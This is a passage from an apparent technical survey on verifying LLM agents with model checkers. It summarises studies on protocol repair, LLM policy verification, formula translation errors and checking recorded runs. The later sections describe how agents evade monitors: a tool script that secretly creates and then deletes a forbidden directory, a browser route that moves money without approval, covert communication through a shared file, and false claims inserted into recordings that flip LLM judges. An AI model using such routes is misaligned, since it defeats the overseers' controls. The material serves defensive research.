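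Allegrini and colleagues specify these properties but don't check an implementation against them. Checking even a small model with one failing sub-task would have exposed the conflict. They also assume that the validation module works correctly, so a proof of the second formula would show that every tool passed validation, but not that every tool is harmless.

### Repairing a protocol with counterexamples

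When several language models work at the same time, they can block each other. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, use a model checker to find such problems before the agents start:

- A language model reads a task description and lists the agents, the channels on which they may send messages, and the locks that give one agent at a time access to a shared resource.
- It writes a protocol for each agent in PlusCal, a notation that a program can translate into TLA+.
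- The model checker TLC searches for a violation. If it finds one, the language model gets the counterexample and revises the protocol, and TLC checks it again.

The protocol represents each decision an agent will make later, such as whether to approve a document or ask for changes, as a free choice. TLC explores both options in every possible order of the agents' steps. It checks that no two agents hold the same lock, that the agents never reach a deadlock (a state where none of them can act), and that no locks are held or messages unread at the end. To keep the search finite, it usually limits each channel to three waiting messages.

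Xia and colleagues tested the method on 48 tasks with three to seven agents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a protocol that passed on the first attempt in 30 tasks: 14 of the 16 easy ones, 12 of the 16 medium ones and 4 of the 16 hard ones. The protocols for the other 18 tasks passed after one to four repairs. TLC checked each final protocol in less than a minute, even the largest, which had 7.7 million states.

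Of the 29 repairs, 20 dealt with deadlocks. In six of these, a coordinating agent stopped after it had received the expected number of messages. If another agent then resent its message after a failed tool call, no agent was left to read it. Tasks that used only locks never needed a repair, probably because taking locks in a fixed order is a well-known solution.

The agents then carried out the tasks in simulation, with each agent's part of the protocol in its prompt. In most of the versions tested, software also restricted what the agents could do. These are the results for GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs per row:

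| How the agents coordinated | Met all objectives | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the prompt, and a monitor that rejects undeclared channels and locks | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in the prompt, no such monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator that handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room without a protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

In a livelock, the agents keep acting but make no progress. The mediator prevented the most deadlocks but couldn't adapt when a tool failed. As a result, many runs ended with part of the task undone.

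With the weaker GPT-5 nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points in the versions with the monitor or mediator and by about 33 in the other two. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol with preventing much of the loss. But the agents without the monitor also had the protocol in their prompts, so this comparison mainly shows the benefit of enforcing it.

A separate experiment on 15 tasks gives better evidence for verification. It used the same monitor throughout and compared protocols that had passed TLC with protocols that hadn't. The verified protocols reduced deadlocks and livelocks from 31.1% of runs to 14.1%.

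Some of the verified protocols got stuck even though TLC had proved that they can't deadlock. One reason is that the proof covers agents that follow the protocol step by step, but the monitor checks only whether a channel or lock exists. An agent can still cause a deadlock by taking two permitted locks in the wrong order. Xia and colleagues suggest a monitor that also tracks each agent's position in the protocol, which could prevent this.

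Another reason is that TLC didn't check liveness, so the proof didn't exclude livelocks. Xia and colleagues left liveness out because a reviewer may legitimately reject a document forever, and requiring every run to end would rule out correct protocols. They could instead have checked termination under the assumption that each reviewer eventually approves.

Repairs can also change what TLC checks. In five cases TLC ran out of time, and the repair shortened the message queues or simplified how the protocol modelled retries. The proof then applies to the simplified protocol, which may leave out something the task needs.

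### Checking the language model's own choices

If the environment is small enough, we can check what the language model does in every reachable state instead of treating it as unpredictable. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, start with a Markov decision process and describe its initial state to a language model in words. The language model chooses an action, and their tool adds the states that this action can lead to. The tool repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. The result is a Markov chain, for which the probabilistic model checker Storm can calculate the exact probability that something bad eventually happens. The requirements are written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which replaces CTL's path quantifiers with probabilities.

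One of the environments is a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one without falling into a hole, but it slips sideways on two moves out of three. Four of the five small open models tested fall into a hole with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventional network trained on the task.

The fifth model, Mistral, has a probability of 0, but like the battery agent with θ = 3, its agent is safe because it never completes its task. Its Markov chain has only four states, and every route to the goal passes through at least seven squares. The chain's four states and ten transitions are exactly what we would get if Mistral always answered "up", which would make the agent slide along the top row forever.

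These results are exact but apply only to a narrow setting. The language model receives only the current state, and a fixed random seed makes it give the same answer whenever that state recurs. Another seed or a reworded prompt could produce a different policy, which would need its own check. Most agents in use keep a history of the conversation, and the number of possible histories soon becomes too large for this method.

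### Does the formula say what was meant?

Someone has to translate the requirements into formulas, and Greenman and colleagues showed that people make many mistakes when they do this. Language models can help, but they may also change the meaning of the requirements.

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used language models to translate a written plan into a model for the model checker NuSMV, and its goal into an LTL formula of the form ◇*goal*. NuSMV then checked whether the plan reaches the goal. For comparison, the same language models judged the plans directly.

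| Language model | Unusable translations | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy when judging directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.61% | 52.06% | 80.37% |
| GPT-5 | 6.87% | 95.89% | 99.59% |

If we count unusable translations as errors, the accuracy of the formal method falls to about 34% for GPT-4o and 89% for GPT-5. Using a model checker therefore made the verdicts worse in both cases. NuSMV's answer is reliable for the model it receives, but some of the models GPT-5 produced passed the check without fully reflecting the plan. The translation is still useful if a person reads it, because it shows exactly what was checked.

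The risk is greater if one system writes both the model and the properties. *SpecMAS* describes a set of agents that turn a written procedure into a NuSMV model and a list of properties, then correct the model until it satisfies all of them. This proves only that the final model and the properties agree, so the proof will succeed even if the agents misread the procedure in the same way for both.

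*AgentVerify* limits how written requirements can be translated into formulas by providing 23 templates, such as one that forbids sending an email after deleting a file. A program matches each requirement to a template. In a test with 23 requirements, all the resulting formulas passed the program's own checks, but these checks don't establish that a formula expresses its requirement. For five of the requirements, the right template wasn't among the program's first five suggestions.

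Even a correct template can depend on a proposition that no program can evaluate reliably. For example, one template forbids deceptive answers to people. It can be checked only if something outside the logic has already labelled each answer as deceptive or honest.

In *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate safety rules for factory robots into formulas. An expert has to confirm each formula before the system uses it to check plans. The expert needs to read carefully, because a formula can require more than the intended rule. The paper describes its example ¬B U A as a precedence rule, a rule about order, but as we saw with the payment agent, this formula also requires A to happen, so it would reject a plan that contains neither task.

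### Checking recorded runs

LTL can also be used to judge what an agent has already done. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents RAS-Eval, a framework that records an agent's tool calls, their results and selected facts about the computer, such as whether a certain file exists. RAS-Eval turns the recording into a model with a single path and passes it to nuXmv. For example, if the agent reads README.md, the path has four states: the start, the call, the result and a final state that repeats forever.

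Because the final state repeats, every formula is either true or false. If the agent hasn't paid by the end of the recording, ◇*paid* is false, whereas a monitor would still return "?". The false verdict makes sense if the run is over. Any verdict covers only one run and doesn't show what the agent might do in the next.

The usual alternative is to ask another language model whether the run was secure. Fu and colleagues changed the recordings in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as adding a false claim that the agent had behaved securely. At least one of four such changes reversed a language model's security verdict in 25.4% of cases, and the verdict of an agent that could inspect the files in 40.9%. The LTL verdicts never changed. But a wrong formula gives the same wrong verdict every time, and a language model also wrote these formulas. After spot checks, the researchers revised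 128 of the 956 formulas for ordinary tasks, mostly because those formulas were too strict.

*AgentVerify* also checks recorded runs, and reports correct answers in 13 of 15 scenarios (86.67%), against 12 (80.00%) for simple conditions checked before and after each action. The preprint reports that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.43), so it is not evidence that temporal logic helped. *AgentVerify*'s LTL monitor, which watched the agent during the run, was right in only one scenario, because most violations took longer to unfold than its time limit allowed.

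### Can the agent act outside the model?

A tool call may do more than its name suggests. In an example from Fu and colleagues, an agent editing documents runs a script called audit.py, which secretly creates a forbidden directory. A later step deletes the directory. The list of tool calls shows only that the script ran, and the final state of the computer shows no trace of the directory. RAS-Eval detects the violation because it checks for the directory after each step.

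To measure how much this matters, Fu and colleagues removed the observations of the computer and judged the same runs from the tool calls alone. The security verdict changed in 47.0% of cases. For attacks hidden in a tool's code, it changed in every case, and all successful attacks went unnoticed.

A proof about an orchestrator has the same weakness. Suppose our payment agent can also use a web browser in which the customer is logged in to the bank. It can then move money without a *pay* output. If it does, the orchestrator's variable *transfer* remains false, so □(*transfer* → *approved*) is still true even though nobody approved the payment. Similarly, two agents with no channel between them in the model can still communicate through a file that both can read and write.

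What the payment proof takes for granted is

□(*money moves* → *transfer*)

where *money moves* describes the real bank account. Lim and colleagues state a similar condition openly, as an assumption that every event relevant to safety is observable. We can't prove it from the orchestrator's rules, because they don't describe the browser. An engineer has to make it true by other means, for example by storing the bank password where only the orchestrator can read it and blocking the agent's other network connections. Comparing the bank statement with the orchestrator's log can reveal a payment that bypassed it, but only after the money has gone.
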